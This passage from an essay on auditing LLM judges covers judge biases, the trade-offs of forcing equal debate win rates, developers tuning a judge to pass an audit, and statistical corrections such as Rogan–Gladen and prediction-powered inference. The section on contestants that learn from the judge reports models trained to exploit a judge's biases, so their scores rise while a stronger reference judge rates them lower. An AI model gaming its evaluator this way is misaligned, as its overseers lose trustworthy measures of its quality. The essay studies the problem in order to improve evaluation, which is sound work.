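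Prompting the judge to criticise its own verdict worked better, improving results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. It was less effective against fabricated citations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 26 percent of its mistakes on that test after self-criticism, compared with 58 percent when the instructions warned it about such citations beforehand. It often identified a citation as false but still labelled its original verdict unbiased.

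### Should each side win half the time?

One side may deserve to win more often than the other, so forcing equal win rates can turn right verdicts into wrong ones. Suppose the affirmative deserves to win 60 of 100 debates and a perfect judge gives it those 60. Adjusting the judge until each side wins 50 would make ten affirmative contestants lose debates they deserved to win, and the judge's accuracy would fall from 100 to 90 percent.

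Making the totals equal can add wrong verdicts even when each side deserves to win half the debates. Suppose each side deserves to win 50 of 100 debates, but a biased judge gives the affirmative its 50 and ten more. The group reverses ten of those 60 verdicts at random to make the totals equal. On average it corrects fewer than two mistakes and makes more than eight new ones, so the number of wrong verdicts rises from 10 to about 17. To improve the judge, the group has to find the mistaken verdicts, and it can't identify them from the total.

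Competitions provide the best argument for equal win rates. A coin toss decides who gets the harder side, and the organisers want to find the better debater, not the better policy. If the affirmative wins 60 percent of debates between equal teams, a team that draws the negative has a 40 percent chance of winning for reasons unrelated to its skill. Organisers could reasonably ask judges to give more credit for defending a hard position, as long as everyone knows the rule beforehand. The board game Go similarly gives White extra points because Black moves first.

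Correcting an imbalance in win rates changes what a verdict means. A spectator who wants to know whether rent control works would learn less from a debate if the judge had compensated the weaker side. A judge required to produce equal win rates would have to rule for the affirmative in half of all debates on lowering the voting age to three.

Organisers can often give teams equal chances without changing the verdicts. Over six rounds against equal opponents, a team can expect 3.6 wins if it always argues the affirmative and 2.4 if it always argues the negative. If it argues each side three times, it can expect 3.

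Hanes proposes a more flexible schedule than the traditional one, in which teams switch sides after every odd-numbered round. Organisers would pair the teams before assigning sides. After two rounds, about a quarter of the teams would have argued the affirmative twice and another quarter the negative twice. In the third round, those teams would argue the side they had missed. If the tournament has an even number of rounds, organisers would pair the last one in the traditional way, so that every team argues each side equally often.

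A schedule can't balance the sides in a single knockout debate, so the coin toss that assigns them may decide which team is eliminated. Human teams rarely have time to repeat a debate with the sides swapped, but language models do. The research group could therefore compare its debaters fairly by having them argue both sides, without changing the judge's verdicts on each motion.

### Tuning a judge to pass

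A developer who knows how the audit works can adjust the judge until it passes. Suppose each side deserved to win 500 of the 1,000 debates, and the judge's only mistakes were in 60 housing debates that it wrongly gave to the negative. The developer adds an instruction to favour the affirmative in close debates. The housing mistakes remain, but the judge now also gives the affirmative 60 debates about voting that the negative should have won. Each side now wins 500 debates, but the number of wrong verdicts has doubled to 120.

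This is a thought experiment, but the GPT-3.5 pilot described earlier suggests that offsetting biases can also arise by accident. Checking each topic separately would expose the problem in the thought experiment, unless the developer had also tuned the judge on the per-topic figures.

A developer who tries many versions of a judge can get a passing result even if none of them is any better. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of instructions, each on a fresh sample of 100 debates, and with every set the judge has a 55 percent chance of picking the negative side. The chance that the negative side wins 50 or fewer debates in at least one sample is about 98 percent. To guard against this, the auditor should test the chosen version again on debates that the developer has not seen.

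A more specific test can also reward the wrong behavior. In three of the tests that Yin and colleagues built, the incorrect answer was always the one with the fabricated citations, confident wording or professional formatting. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would therefore get a perfect score on the citation test, but would also reject well-sourced answers in ordinary use. Adding pairs in which the correct answer has a genuine citation would expose this bias.

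### Contestants that learn from the judge

An audit can also go out of date because the contestants change. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that when models were trained against some judges, their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from a stronger reference judge kept falling.

Length statistics can shift in the same way. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences whose answers averaged about 200 characters longer than those of a version trained on a simpler rule. The first model scored poorly on AlpacaEval, probably because the benchmark's length adjustment penalised its longer answers.

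Training could hide the judge's bias from an audit. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 percent of the time because the judge is biased toward length. If every contestant learns to write up to the word limit, answers no longer differ in length, so length no longer correlates with winning. The judge is still biased, and its bias has made every answer longer. Auditors could still detect the bias by keeping a fixed set of old answers, padding some of them, and having the judge compare the padded versions with the originals.

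### What a sample of trusted labels adds

A group can pay experts to check some verdicts. Suppose a judge compares model X with a rival on 1,000 factual questions and gives X 600 wins. Experts then determine the right verdict on a random sample of 200 questions. They find that X deserved to win 100 and lose the other 100. The judge agreed with them on 90 of the wins and 70 of the losses.

Lee and colleagues write the Rogan–Gladen correction as

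corrected share = (*w* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *w* is the win rate the judge reports, *q*₁ is the share of deserved wins it recognises, and *q*₀ is the share of deserved losses it recognises. (In the earlier notation, *q*₁ is *a* and *q*₀ is 1 − *b*.) For model X this gives

(0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50 percent

As far as anyone can tell, X is therefore no better than its rival. The correction adjusts only the total and doesn't show which of X's 600 wins were undeserved.

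The corrected share also has a wide margin of error, because the group has only estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁. Lee and colleagues' 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent. The judge's raw figure seemed much more precise, with an interval of 57 to 63 percent, but that interval excludes the corrected share.

The group would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge and using only the experts' labels, which put X's share between 43 and 57 percent. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited judged cases, a judge that is equally accurate on deserved wins and deserved losses has to be right more than about 85 percent of the time before the corrected estimate can improve on the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

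*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sources differently. It starts with the share in the labelled sample and uses the judge to correct for an unrepresentative draw:

estimate = labelled share + *λ* × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on labelled pairs)

If the judge gave X 62 percent of the labelled pairs but 60 percent overall, the labelled sample probably favoured X slightly. With *λ* at 0.6, the estimate would be 1.2 points below the labelled share. A poor judge gets a *λ* near zero, so with enough labels the result should be no less precise than the labels alone. With very few labels it can be less precise, and Arawjo sets a minimum of 15.

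The labeled answers should come from the models being compared. On Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. Correcting both models' scores with one set of labels put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with one judge and 22 with another, and both intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

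Labels can also help an auditor decide whether to adjust for length. Xu and colleagues found that an adjustment helped five cheap, biased judges find the best answers, but did harm where longer answers were better. They propose testing the adjustment on at least ten items with trusted labels and using it only if it improves agreement with those labels. This test never led to a harmful adjustment in 6,000 decisions, though their sample could not rule out an error rate of up to 6 percent.

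When reviewers have chosen what to check, Zhang and colleagues reverse the judge's verdicts that least resemble the ones people have confirmed. This assumes that good verdicts resemble one another in the model's numerical representation of the text. An auditor with a random sample doesn't need that assumption.

### When nobody can supply the labels

The research group can't obtain correct verdicts for debates about rent control. It could ask 200 citizens to decide a sample of the debates and correct its automated judge to match them. The corrected results would estimate what those citizens would decide, which may be what a public consultation needs. They would not show who deserved to win, since the citizens may share the judge's biases.

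Without labels, the group can still randomise the slots, have its debaters argue both sides, and publish the unadjusted win rates for each motion. It can also show readers how much the affirmative's deserved win rate depends on what they assume about the judge. The affirmative won 44 percent of the debates, which is what it deserved if the judge is perfect. If the judge recognises 80 percent of the affirmative's deserved wins and gives it 8 percent of the debates it should lose, the affirmative deserved 50 percent, since (0.44 − 0.08)/(0.80 − 0.08) = 0.5.
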